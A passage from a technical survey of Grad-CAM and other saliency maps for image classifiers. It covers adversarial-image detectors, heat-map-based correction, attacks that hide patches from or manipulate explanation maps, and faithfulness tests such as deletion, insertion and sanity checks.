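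A detector can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at the low false-alarm rates it would need in deployment. On CIFAR-100, ML-LOO had an AUROC of 0.958 for detecting Carlini–Wagner attacks on a DenseNet, another type of convolutional network. When Yang and colleagues allowed false alarms on only 1% of clean images, ML-LOO caught 7% of the attacks.

ML-LOO also works less well on very small perturbations. Yang and colleagues trained it on PGD attacks of mixed strength and tested it on weak and strong ones separately. At ε = 0.03, or about 8/255, the AUROC was 0.996, and the detector caught 89% of attacks with 1% false alarms. At ε = 0.005, or about 1.3/255, the AUROC fell to 0.767, and the detector caught 9% of attacks at the same false-alarm rate. If the thresholds from the bird photographs also hold for these much smaller images, ML-LOO is much worse at detecting perturbations that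 most people would miss than ones they could see.

PASA (Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues, 2024) detects adversarial images by adding Gaussian noise to the incoming image and measuring how much the logits and the Integrated Gradients map change. It learns its thresholds from clean images alone, so it doesn't depend on examples of a particular attack. Bhusal and colleagues report that its AUROC was on average 14% higher than that of comparable detectors on CIFAR-10 and 35% higher on ImageNet.

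Whether random noise changes the output more for adversarial or clean images reportedly depends on the dataset. For handwritten digits, it changes the output more for adversarial images. For more complex images, it can change the output more for clean ones, because they lie close to a decision boundary, while the adversarial images have already moved into a region where further noise matters less. An unstable output or heat map is therefore not a general sign of an attack.

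*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) detects adversarial images by attributing the network's output to trusted example images instead of to pixels. The method makes many small random changes to the network's parameters and records how the loss on each image changes. If a test image depends on the same internal processing as the trusted images, its loss should rise and fall with theirs. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the method scored 0.982 on PGD, 0.880 on FGSM, 0.972 on AutoAttack (a combination of strong attacks) and 0.888 on Square (a black-box attack).

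| Detector, on a ResNet and CIFAR-10 | AUROC on PGD | AUROC on FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| ML-LOO, trained on the same attack | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| ML-LOO, trained only on Carlini–Wagner | 0.879 | 0.796 |
| Lyons Keenan and colleagues, no attack examples used for training | 0.982 | 0.880 |

The fairer comparison is with the middle row, since a defender rarely knows which attack to expect. The 2026 detector does better there, although the ResNets differ and the attacks may differ in strength. The detector also had an advantage because it was scored offline, with access to all the test images at once, and could use the correlations among them. It produces no heat map, so we can't infer from its success where in the image an attack acts.

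### Correcting the image with a heat map

If the attack depends on the region that supports the wrong class, disrupting that region should restore the right label. Kao, Chen and colleagues tested this idea in *Rectifying adversarial inputs using XAI techniques* (2022). They assume that a detector has already flagged the image. They then use Integrated Grad-CAM, which averages gradients along a path as Integrated Gradients does, to map the region supporting the wrongly predicted class. They randomly delete pixels in the highlighted area or replace them with blurred ones, then classify the image again. After repeating this several times, they combine the results to choose the final label.

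The table shows the share of adversarial images corrected for a ResNet trained on 15 ImageNet classes. Both attacks limit the largest change to any pixel.

| Correction | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Delete random pixels anywhere | 18% | 23% |
| Delete pixels where Integrated Grad-CAM is hot | 19.2% | 17.9% |
| Blur the whole image | 15.4% | 28.6% |
| Blur pixels where Grad-CAM is hot | 42.3% | 42.9% |
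| Blur pixels where Integrated Grad-CAM is hot | 53.8% | 53.6% |
| Autoencoder (a network that reconstructs the image) | 64.4% | 70.8% |
| iGOS with JPEG compression | 73.1% | 92.9% |

Kao and colleagues conclude that their CAM-based corrections don't beat the baselines. On these images, blurring the hot area works much better than blurring everything, but that may be because it leaves more of the picture intact. Deletion tests more closely whether the location matters. For six of the seven attacks in the study, the result of deleting pixels in the hot area fell within the range reported for random deletion, and for the other it was better. Using the map to choose which pixels to delete therefore made little difference, although the two methods may not have deleted the same number of pixels.

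iGOS, the method that worked best, selects pixels by their measured effect on the output. It searches for a mask that lowers the predicted class's score when blurred pixels replace the original ones. Without JPEG compression, it corrected 50% of the FGSM images and 57.1% of the PGD images.

### Attackers who know about the detector

An attacker who knows how a detector works can look for a perturbation that fools both the classifier and the detector. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten earlier detectors and evaded all of them this way. On simple datasets, the attacks needed slightly more distortion, but on more complex ones the perturbed images still looked identical to the originals.

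Two of the attribution-based detectors have been tested against such an attacker. Yang and colleagues report in the 2020 version of their paper that ML-LOO remains competitive when the attacker has complete access to the detector. Bhusal and colleagues report the same for PASA and add that attacking the prediction and the attribution map together takes more computation.

Neither the published tests of NoiseCAM nor the adversarial-image test by Lyons Keenan and colleagues includes an attacker who knows about the defence. The attacks in the correction study by Kao and colleagues also target only the classifier. These results apply to attackers who don't expect a detector or a correction step. An attacker who expected one could add a penalty to the attack for every sign the defence looks for.

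## Two tests in which the true cause is known

We can judge whether a heat map is correct only if we know which part of the image caused the error. Attacks such as FGSM and PGD don't reveal this, because they change nearly every pixel. A map that highlights the background for the new class could be correct, since the perturbation may have made the background resemble that class to the network, but so could a map that still highlights the object.

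In *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018) attacked 5,000 ImageNet photographs with perturbations spread over the whole image (ε = 8/255) and compared the Grad-CAM map for the original class before and after. On average, PGD moved 23% of the heat in the map, and an attack aimed at the map as well as the label moved 36%. The maps failed to locate the object in 66.7% of clean images, 67.7% after PGD and 76.0% after the second attack. Subramanya and colleagues caution that such results don't necessarily show that Grad-CAM is wrong, since a full-image perturbation can create real evidence for a class in new places.

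In two other experiments, the true cause is known. In one, the attack can change only a small square of the image. In the other, the network has no access to part of the image.

### An attack confined to one corner

In their main experiment, Subramanya and colleagues restrict the attack to a 64 by 64 pixel square in the top left corner of a 224 by 224 image. The square covers 8.2% of the area and seldom overlaps the main object. Its pixels can change by any amount, so the perturbation is no longer imperceptible. But the researchers know that the square causes the changed prediction, because restoring its original pixels would restore the original prediction.

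They chose a wrong target class at random for each image and drew the Grad-CAM map for that class, which is also the predicted class whenever the attack succeeds. They then measured the share of the map's heat that fell on the patch. A map with equal heat everywhere would have 8.2% of its heat there.

Grad-CAM highlighted ordinary patches well enough that a person looking at the maps would usually find the patch. On VGG-19, a deeper version of VGG-16, the targeted attack succeeded on 99.98% of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, and 76.26% of the heat fell on the patch.

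Subramanya and colleagues then had the attack search for colours that would both produce the target class and keep that class's heat away from the patch. The patch's share of the heat fell to 6.80%, slightly less than its share of the image area, and the success rate fell to 77.88%. The failed attacks can't account for the low share of heat. Even if the patch had received no heat in the failures, it would have received only 8.7% on average in the successes.

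| Network and attack | Success, ordinary patch | Success, hidden patch | Heat on ordinary patch | Heat on hidden patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, targeted | 99.98% | 77.88% | 76.26% | 6.80% |
| VGG-19, untargeted | 99.94% | 99.95% | 50.87% | 2.61% |
| ResNet-34, targeted | 100.0% | 90.3% | 61.9% | 8.2% |
| DenseNet-121, targeted | 99.9% | 93.6% | 71.3% | 5.3% |
| GAIN, targeted | 94.34% | 94.70% | 37.90% | 3.2% |

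Hiding the patch lowered the attack's success rate by 22 percentage points in the first row but did not lower it in the untargeted attack, where any wrong class counts as a success. GAIN is a version of VGG-19 trained with object outlines to make its Grad-CAM maps more accurate. The hidden patch fooled it as often as the ordinary one did.

A cold spot in the corner might look suspicious, so Subramanya and colleagues made another version that pushed heat towards the top right corner and produced a more even map. This version left 15% of the heat on the patch, and the network predicted the target class in 83.5% of images.

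Grad-CAM could be useful even if it fails under deliberate attack, but it also missed some ordinary patches, which were not built to defeat it. In a further test on GAIN, the team computed one patch for each of 20 target classes and pasted it onto photographs that had not been used to compute it. The ordinary patch for "bus" succeeded on 92.6% of these photographs but received 0.0% of the heat, and the one for "potted plant" succeeded on 98.7% and received 1.1%. For most of the other classes, the ordinary patch received well over half of the heat. Grad-CAM therefore usually finds a patch that nobody has tried to hide, but it can miss one completely.

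The attack also partly hid the patches from occlusion maps, which measure how the output changes when a small black box covers each part of the image, instead of relying on gradients. Selvaraju and colleagues used a similar covering test to check Grad-CAM. On GAIN, the share of the occlusion map's heat on the patch fell from 80.44% to 31.59%, although the attack targeted only Grad-CAM. The remaining share was still nearly four times the patch's share of the image area, so Subramanya and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the patch as hidden from both methods. A small box may also understate the patch's importance if parts of the patch can substitute for one another, the problem Wang and colleagues found with leave-one-out scores.

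### Is heat outside the patch a mistake?

Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, developed a patch that people rarely notice. It covers 14% of the image, and its colours follow those of the picture underneath. Twenty-eight people who viewed pairs of clean and attacked images picked out the attacked one only 4.2% of the time. The targeted attack succeeded on more than 99% of ImageNet photographs for each of four networks.

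Dutta and Zhang didn't train the patch to avoid Grad-CAM, but the hottest point of the map often lay outside the patch. This happened in 53.70% of images for ResNet-50, in 72% to 73% for VGG-16 and a small vision transformer, and in 81.30% for a larger transformer. They present this as evidence that the attack is stealthy, because several defences look for patches in the most highlighted area.

A randomly placed point would fall inside a patch of this size 14% of the time. On ResNet-50, the hottest point fell inside 46% of the time, more than three times as often. But Dutta and Zhang use the clean image's Grad-CAM map to help choose where the patch goes, so the patch tends to sit where the true class already had a lot of heat. A better baseline than chance would be how often the clean map's hottest point lies in the same square, which they don't report.

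They also don't specify which class the maps explain in this test. If it is the true class, heat outside the patch may be correct, because the attack covers an area that supported that class and lowers its probability, so the strongest remaining support could well lie elsewhere. Only a map for the target class would raise the same problem as the hidden patches.

A target-class map could accurately describe the last convolutional layer even if its heat lies outside the patch. Each cell in that layer depends on a wide area of the image, so a patch in the corner can raise activations in the middle of the grid that support "soccer ball". Heat in the middle then correctly shows where those activations are, although the pixels there are unchanged.

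The ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 results point to this explanation, provided that the maps came from the last convolutional layer, as is usual. Before the ReLU, the cells of the map on these networks add up to the class's logit, apart from a constant, as they did for the heron and the boat, so Grad-CAM divides the logit among the cells correctly. The map becomes misleading when software enlarges the grid and lays it over the photograph as though each cell described only the pixels beneath it.

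The patches that Subramanya and colleagues reused across photographs are evidence against another possibility, that a patch changes how the network processes the rest of the scene so that a round white dog, for example, does contribute to "soccer ball". Of the 20 hidden patches, 17 produced their target class in more than 90% of test images, and none received more than 3.7% of the heat. A patch that works on almost any photograph can't depend much on what else is in the picture, so the maps mostly highlighted pixels that had little to do with the error.

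Dutta and Zhang compute each patch for one image, so their result leaves both possibilities open. Replacing everything outside the patch with plain grey would help decide between them. If the network still output the target class, it would not have needed the surroundings. Neither study reports this test.

### Heat on a region the network cannot use

While the patch experiment has a known location for the cause of the error, the blocked network of Taimeskhanov and colleagues has a location known to have no effect, so any heat there is a mistake.

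The block is in the first dense layer, where the weights are zero for the bottom nine rows of the 14 by 14 input feature maps. The cells just above those rows still receive some information from lower in the image, because convolutional filters overlap. Even with this overlap, the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, cannot affect the output. The blocked network's top-five accuracy was only 3.4 percentage points lower than that of an unblocked version.

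Taimeskhanov and colleagues then made two sets of 100 images. Each image shows two animals of the same kind, with one in the blocked strip. The images in the first set combine parts of real photographs, and those in the second come from an image generator. They scored each map by dividing the Euclidean norm of the heat in the strip by the norm over the whole map. A uniform map scores about 0.49, and a correct map scores 0.

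| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.227 | 0.216 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.288 | 0.285 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.517 | 0.558 |
| HiResCAM | 0 | 0 |

Grad-CAM puts much less heat in the strip than a uniform map does, so its map partly reflects the block. Eigen-CAM does no better than a uniform map, which makes sense because it ignores the dense layers, where the block is. The images are a demanding test because each has an animal in the strip that the feature maps can respond to. An empty patch of lawn would probably have attracted less heat.

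### How averaging puts the heat in the wrong place

A small example shows how averaging the gradient into a single weight per feature map causes the error. Suppose the last convolutional layer has one feature map of 2 by 2 cells, and the final layer has a separate weight for each cell. The weights are 0.8 and 0.4 in the top row and zero in the bottom row, so the bottom row cannot affect the logit. The derivative of the logit with respect to each activation is that cell's weight, so averaging the gradient gives the feature map a single weight of (0.8 + 0.4 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.3.

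| Cell | Activation | Weight | True contribution to the logit | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Top right | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

The whole logit of 0.8 comes from the top left, but Grad-CAM makes the bottom right three times as hot. The bottom right has a strong activation, and averaging gives it a positive weight that comes from the top row. Averaging can also hide a region that matters. If the weights in the top row were 1 and −1, they would cancel out and the map would be blank.

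Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that, in a simple network with random weights and a blocked lower half, the expected heat is positive wherever the image isn't blank. Before training, each feature map's weight is as likely to be negative as positive, but the ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so only positive totals contribute to the average. The theorem covers untrained networks, so the experiment was needed to show that the problem persists after training.

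Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, had already identified the averaging problem and proposed a remedy. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by the derivative at its own position and only then adds up the feature maps:

$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}$$

In the example, this gives 0.8 at the top left and 0 everywhere else, which matches the true contributions. Draelos and Carin prove that the match holds for any network with a single dense layer after its last convolutional layer. Their proof does not cover networks with several dense layers, such as VGG-16.

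On ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM produce the same maps at the last convolutional layer. These networks average each feature map before the final layer, so the derivative is already the same at every position, and Grad-CAM's averaging of it changes nothing. That averaging is therefore a reason to doubt the VGG-16 maps in the airliner test and the random-noise experiment, but not last-layer maps from an ordinary ResNet. HiResCAM also wouldn't have exposed the hidden patches on ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121.

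HiResCAM correctly describes the last layer, but enlarging the grid again assigns the heat to the wrong pixels. In the blocked network, the derivative is zero in nine of the 14 rows of cells, so the enlarged map is blank over 61% of the image, although the network can use all but 24% of it. Much of the rest of the blank area affects the output through cells higher up whose filters reach down into it.

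People tend to prefer Grad-CAM's maps to HiResCAM's, although Grad-CAM's are less accurate. Draelos and Carin altered a ResNet-34 so that the two methods would produce different maps, then asked online workers to compare 250 pairs. For most kinds of object, the workers judged the Grad-CAM map larger, smoother and more focused on the object. For sofas, 80% of answers rated Grad-CAM as more focused and 13% chose HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin argue that how well a map matches an object's outline is a bad test of an explanation, because a network may rely on the water to recognise a boat.

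### Does the map depend on what the network learned?

Grad-CAM has passed a basic test that some other methods fail. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and checked whether the maps changed. In a second check, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised them. A map that looks the same after either change can't explain anything the network learned about the images and their labels.

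Grad-CAM's maps changed in both checks. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised, and both methods behaved much like a simple edge detector. This weakens earlier evidence from Selvaraju and colleagues, who used Guided Grad-CAM when they found reasonable explanations for VGG-16's odd mistakes. A picture that looks equally reasonable with random weights is weak evidence of why the network made those mistakes.

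How well Grad-CAM does in this test depends partly on how change is measured. When Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM to compare maps from Inception v3 before and after randomising its weights, Grad-CAM's scores stayed high, close to those of the two methods that failed. Two Grad-CAM maps can therefore have a high SSIM score even when one comes from a network with randomised weights. This is a reason for caution about the shifts in the face-recognition study, which also used SSIM.

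Passing these checks rules out a map that ignores the network, but it doesn't establish that the map highlights the regions the network uses. A map could change completely when the weights change and still highlight a strip the network never uses. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, notes that the outcome depends on the combination of method, network and task, so a failure in one setting doesn't show that a method ignores the weights in general. She also notes that results from tests with a known answer may not carry over to real data.

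### Deletion and insertion tests

A more direct test of faithfulness removes pixels from an image, starting with those the map scores highest, and tracks the probability of the predicted class. If the map is faithful, the probability should drop quickly, leaving a small area under the curve. The insertion test instead starts from a blurred or empty image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a faithful map should give a large area. Removing or restoring pixels in random order provides a control.

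Grad-CAM did well on several such tests in 2026. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) tested it on a small convolutional network that recognises hand signs. Over 200 images, Grad-CAM clearly beat both the random order and Grad-CAM++, which scored 0.110 on deletion and 0.774 on insertion. Grad-CAM's maps also passed a weight-randomisation check.

| Test | Grad-CAM | Random order |
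|---|---|---|
| Hand signs, deletion (lower is better) | 0.081 | 0.211 |
| Hand signs, insertion (higher is better) | 0.888 | 0.605 |
| Breast MRI, deletion by attention masking | 0.336 | 0.512 |
| Breast MRI, deletion by black squares | 0.347 | 0.355 |
| Breast MRI, insertion by attention masking | 0.637 | 0.505 |

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) reports the breast MRI results, which come from a vision transformer. The results depend heavily on how a region is removed. With attention masking, which makes the transformer skip the region altogether, Grad-CAM was well ahead of the random order. Covering the region with black instead almost eliminated this lead, probably because black squares are so unlike anything in the training images that they disrupt the network wherever they are placed.

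Grad-CAM also beat HiResCAM in the MRI study, with a deletion score of 0.336 against HiResCAM's 0.417 under attention masking. The proof by Draelos and Carin doesn't cover this kind of network, so the result doesn't contradict it. But the result shows that the theoretically cleaner method doesn't necessarily give the better map on networks the proof doesn't cover.

Some of Grad-CAM's success comes from specifying which class to explain. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged its maps over all three diagnoses, the deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the score for a random order. They used absolute gradients so that positive and negative effects wouldn't cancel.

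The broadest comparison, in *NObSP* (2026), covers 24 combinations of dataset and network and removes whole regions at a time. Grad-CAM had the best average score, 0.606, just ahead of Grad-CAM++ at 0.597 (higher is better). When the researchers changed individual pixels instead, every method scored near zero. Heat maps with such large cells evidently can't show which pixels matter within a region.

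A good score can also mean little if the object fills the picture. In *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of diseased leaves, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ had insertion scores of 0.932 and 0.925, but restoring pixels at random gave 0.902.

Other recent results are less favourable. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) describes a method with finer spatial detail that scored 0.164 on deletion for bird photographs, compared with 0.409 for the best of the older maps. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), Grad-CAM on two kinds of convolutional network had more than twice the deletion score of an attention-based map on a vision transformer. The networks differed as well as the maps, so the maps may not explain the whole difference.

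In the same inspection study, some images produced a Grad-CAM map with no heat at all, and after a slight perturbation the similarity between the old and new maps dropped to zero. A tiny change can therefore register as the largest possible shift. One network's maps, by contrast, were very stable but scored poorly on deletion, and the study suggests that they may have kept highlighting the same irrelevant region.

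Deletion tests show whether the highlighted regions tend to matter for the predicted class across many images. They can't show why the network chose that class over another, because two classes may depend on the same region. Ahmed and Syfullah found this in five unperturbed photographs in which their network had mistaken one hand sign for a similar one. In all five, the maps for the true class and the predicted class both highlighted the signing hand.

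## When the heat map and the label change separately

A shift in a heat map can explain an adversarial error only if the map changes when the label changes and stays much the same when it doesn't. Some of the earlier results are evidence against this pattern. ResNet50 still recognised most faces after its maps had changed, and DeepFool changed labels while most maps stayed nearly the same. Those experiments weren't designed to separate the two changes, but other researchers have deliberately produced each one without the other.

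### Changing the map but not the label

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for perturbations that change a map as much as possible without changing the network's prediction. They tested three methods that score individual pixels: the input gradient, Integrated Gradients, and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its value on a reference image and passes the differences back to the pixels. Every map explained the predicted class, which stayed the same, so each comparison was between two maps for one class. This avoids the problem of the heron and the boat. They scaled each map to sum to 1, so a map that only faded would count as unchanged.

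The main experiment used SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, and 512 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. One attack lowered the scores of the most important pixels, another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third moved importance into a chosen area. As a baseline, Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered each pixel by ε.

The experiments used two main measures of similarity between the heat maps before and after a perturbation. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of all the pixels by importance. The top-1000 intersection is the share of the 1,000 most important pixels, roughly 2% of the image, that remain in the top 1,000 after the perturbation. The attacks lowered both measures far more than the random changes did, while the label stayed the same and the confidence hardly changed. In one photograph of a trailer truck,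 a perturbation with ε = 8/255 moved the highlighted area to a cloud above the truck. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate.

Even random changes at ε = 8/255 left fewer than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels in the top 1,000, whichever method was used to make the map. The maps kept roughly the same shape, though, so the top-1000 intersection overstates the change a viewer would notice. The distance between the centres of mass matched the visible change better. Ghorbani and colleagues call their images indistinguishable from the originals, but people in the bird experiment usually noticed perturbations of this size.

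The attack in *eXIAA* needs no access to the network's parameters. It faintly blends parts of another picture, from the class the network ranks second, into the original. The table shows one of the tested settings, with a blending weight of 6%. The change in a map is the total absolute difference as a percentage of the original map's total. The saliency map is the absolute input gradient.

| Network and method | Change in map, attack | Change in map, random noise | Change in confidence, attack |
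|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, saliency map | 68.9% | 58.3% | 3.3 points |
| ResNet-18, DeepLIFT SHAP | 66.9% | 58.1% | 3.2 points |
| Vision transformer, saliency map | 84.7% | 49.2% | 2.1 points |
| Vision transformer, DeepLIFT SHAP | 129.3% | 68.7% | 3.3 points |

On the convolutional network, noise alone produces about 85% as much change as the attack, so these figures reflect the instability of pixel-level maps more than the effect of the attack. The attack's lead over noise is much clearer on the transformer. Neither *eXIAA* nor Ghorbani and colleagues test Grad-CAM.

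### How a gradient can turn while the output stays still

Ghorbani and colleagues explain the effect by curvature. For a small perturbation δ,

$$\nabla f(x+\delta) \approx \nabla f(x) + H\delta$$

Here $f$ is the logit and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the pixels change. If the logit is a weighted sum of the pixels, $H$ is zero and the gradient is the same for every image. If the logit curves strongly, a tiny δ can greatly change the gradient's direction. The logit changes by about $\nabla f(x)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$, and the two terms can cancel.

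An image with two pixels is enough to see this. Let the logit be

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 5 + x_1 + 50\,x_1x_2$$

and let the only rival class have a fixed logit of 4. The gradient is $(1 + 50x_2,\ 50x_1)$.

| Image | Logit | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Original, (0, 0) | 5.00 | (1, 0) |
| After δ = (0.02, −0.02) | 5.00 | (0, 1) |
| After δ = (−0.02, 0) | 4.98 | (1, −1) |

In the second row, the gradient has turned by 90 degrees and all the importance has moved from one pixel to the other, but the logit has not changed.

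The third row is closer to an ordinary attack, because δ points in the direction that lowers the logit fastest from the original image. The gradient still turns by 45 degrees. Without the term $50x_1x_2$, the gradient wouldn't have turned at all, but the logit would have dropped by the same 0.02. The change in the map is therefore a by-product of the perturbation and doesn't contribute to the drop. Similarly, an attack on the label can shift a map without the shift contributing to the error.

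ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and the gradient jumps when the image crosses from one linear piece to the next. The formula therefore describes a smoothed version of the network. Ghorbani and colleagues computed their perturbations on a smoothed version, and these also worked on the original network.

They use a single neuron, $f = g(w\cdot x)$, to show why the number of pixels matters. The importance of each pixel changes by the fraction

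$$\frac{(w\cdot\delta)\,g''(w\cdot x)}{g'(w\cdot x)}$$

and if δ follows the signs of the weights, $w\cdot\delta$ adds up over all the pixels, much as in the original argument for FGSM. However, the fraction is the same for every pixel. Once the map is scaled to sum to 1, it doesn't change at all. A change in which pixels matter takes at least two neurons.

In a network with a hidden layer, the direction that changes the heat map fastest can differ from the one that changes the logit fastest. Suppose $f = \sum_j v_j\, g(w_j\cdot x)$ and the weight vectors $w_j$ are perpendicular. The logit rises fastest along a weighted sum of all the $w_j$, while the gradient changes fastest along the single $w_j$ whose neuron has the strongest curvature. If 100 neurons contribute equally to the gradient, the two directions are about 84 degrees apart.

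Ghorbani and colleagues measured this angle for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and report that the two directions can be nearly orthogonal. Each image has 3,072 colour values, and in a space with that many dimensions, two random directions are usually within a degree or two of a right angle. The result therefore means that the map's sensitivity and the label's sensitivity are largely unrelated. An attack on the label can still change the map, as the third row of the table shows.

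### Is the changed map wrong?

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the difference between the maps to a fragile network, not to broken methods. A gradient measures sensitivity at one exact input, and the perturbed image is a different input, so on their account both maps are correct.

This is right for the input gradient, since both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are exact in the two-pixel example, but it means the map explains much less. Lowering the second pixel by 0.02 removes the first pixel's influence altogether, yet most readers would take (1, 0) to mean that the second pixel doesn't matter. The gradient is correct only for changes much smaller than the ones a viewer would overlook. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy. Two correct maps wouldn't help that doctor if they pointed to different places in indistinguishable scans.

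The defence also makes it harder to explain errors by pointing to shifts in the heat map. If a faithful map can change completely while the label stays the same, a large change in the map is not evidence of what caused an error.

Grad-CAM must be justified separately because it isn't an exact derivative. It can highlight a region that the network cannot use, as the blocked network showed. A change in the Grad-CAM map may therefore reflect a change in the network's sensitivity or in the approximation error. Covering the newly highlighted area in both images and measuring how much the logit falls each time would help distinguish between the two.

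### Does the curvature argument apply to Grad-CAM?

It applies only in part. Before the ReLU, a small perturbation changes a Grad-CAM map by roughly

$$\sum_k \big(\Delta\alpha_k\, A^k + \alpha_k\, \Delta A^k\big)$$

where $\Delta\alpha_k$ is the change in a feature map's weight and $\Delta A^k$ is the change in its activations. Curvature between the chosen layer and the logit affects only the weights. In VGG-16, the dense layers come in between, so the weights can change from image to image, although averaging over 196 positions probably smooths out some of that. In a ResNet, the weights at the last convolutional layer are constants. Their change is zero, and this part of the argument drops out.

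A ResNet's map can still change while its logit stays fixed, because the activations can move. The cells of the map add up to the logit, apart from a constant, so the logit stays the same if gains in some cells balance losses in others. In the heron's map, the top left could fall from 1.00 to 0.40 while the bottom right rose from 0.20 to 0.80. The logit would still be 1.20, but the peak would be in the opposite corner.

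Boopathy and colleagues tested how much an attack could change the true-class CAM map without changing the label, using networks where CAM and Grad-CAM agree before the ReLU. They compared the maps using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if every pair of positions keeps its order and −1 if every pair swaps. On a Wide ResNet with ordinary training and a reduced version of ImageNet, the correlation averaged 0.851 at ε = 2/255 and 0.673 at 8/255 over 200 images. At 8/255, about 84% of pairs kept their order, so the attack changed the map but left most of its pattern intact. On handwritten digits, a much larger ε of 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale reduced the correlation to −0.085, which leaves no useful resemblance. Neither result has a random-noise baseline.

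### Changing the label but not the map

In a linear classifier, the gradient of each logit is the same for every image, so any attack that changes the label leaves all the gradient maps unchanged. Deep networks aren't linear, but an attack can be designed to change the label while leaving the maps nearly unchanged.

In *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) designed an attack to make a network predict a chosen wrong class while keeping the map for that prediction similar to the original image's map. They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-169, using four explanation methods that included CAM. For every combination of network and explanation method, at least 96% of the attacks produced the chosen class, with an average confidence of 0.98 or more. On average, the areas highlighted before and after the attack shared more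 than half of their combined area, a much larger overlap than with ordinary PGD. The attack also worked on a network that classifies skin lesions.

A person comparing the two predicted-class maps would see the same region highlighted under a different label, as if the map for "boat" now peaked on the heron. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a gap between prediction and explanation, meaning that a map describes only part of what determines the output, so an attacker can change the map and the output partly independently. They also found that an attack on one kind of explanation often didn't work on another. Comparing several kinds of map might therefore expose such an attack, unless the attacker had prepared for all of them.

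### Is it harder to preserve two maps?

Xu and colleagues replied that this attack preserves only the map for the predicted class. In their examples, the maps for both the true class and the target class changed, and they suggested that an attacker would find it hard to keep both intact. They didn't test this, but Boopathy and colleagues did a year later. The monkey image described earlier comes from that study.

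The broader test covered three datasets. For each image, Boopathy and colleagues searched for a successful attack that changed either the true-class CAM map alone or the maps for both classes as little as possible. They then repeated the search with ε 60% larger. The table gives the change per map, divided by the map's own range and summed over its cells, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

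| Dataset | Smallest change, true-class map only | Smallest change, both maps | Effect of a 60% larger ε, one map | Effect of a 60% larger ε, both maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 3.07 | 3.27 | 4.9% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.95 | 2.50 | 8.7% | 3.0% |
| Reduced ImageNet | 49.3 | 62.0 | 6.0% | 2.0% |

The results support Xu and colleagues. When the attack had to preserve both maps, each map changed 6% to 28% more than when the attack had to preserve only that map, and a larger perturbation made less difference. The gap is modest, partly because the single-map attacks also left considerable change in the map they had to preserve.

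The less confident the network is about the clean image, the less an attacker has to change the heat maps to change the label. The lower bound described earlier, half the gap between the two logits on the clean image, is fairly tight. For a small CIFAR-10 network, the median change in the two maps was 4.36 and the median bound was 3.54. But for the tenth of the images the network was least sure about, the bound was 0.52 or less, and an attacker can change the label of such images with very little change to either map.

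The bound applies to raw values, so it guarantees nothing when each map has its own scale. An attack could change the label by halving every value in the true class's map and doubling every value in the target's, yet both maps would look unchanged.

### Mapping a difference between logits

Because a decision depends on differences between logits, *DiffGradCAM* replaces the single logit in Grad-CAM's gradient with a contrast:

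$$\Delta^c = z_c - \beta(\text{all the other logits})$$

The rest of the procedure stays the same. The function β can be the mean of the other logits, the highest of them, or a smooth compromise that gives the highest ones the most weight. With any of these choices, adding the same amount to every logit leaves $\Delta^c$ unchanged, so Lerma and Lucas's modification of VGG-19, which moved every heat map to the top left corner, would have no effect.

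*DiffGradCAM* mainly addresses networks deliberately altered to produce misleading maps. *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie* (2019) had already shown that altering a network can change its Grad-CAM maps a lot while barely changing its predictions. In *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023), researchers trained networks to have meaningless input gradients. Accuracy stayed the same, but the Grad-CAM maps also became unreadable, although the training hadn't targeted the maps.

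*DiffGradCAM* tests its contrastive maps on four ImageNet networks, fine-tuned for one pass through the training data with an added penalty that drew the heat to the edges of the picture. It compares the maps for 5,000 images before and after fine-tuning. The table shows the mean squared difference between the maps, which are scaled from 0 to 1. A lower value means more resistance to the manipulation.

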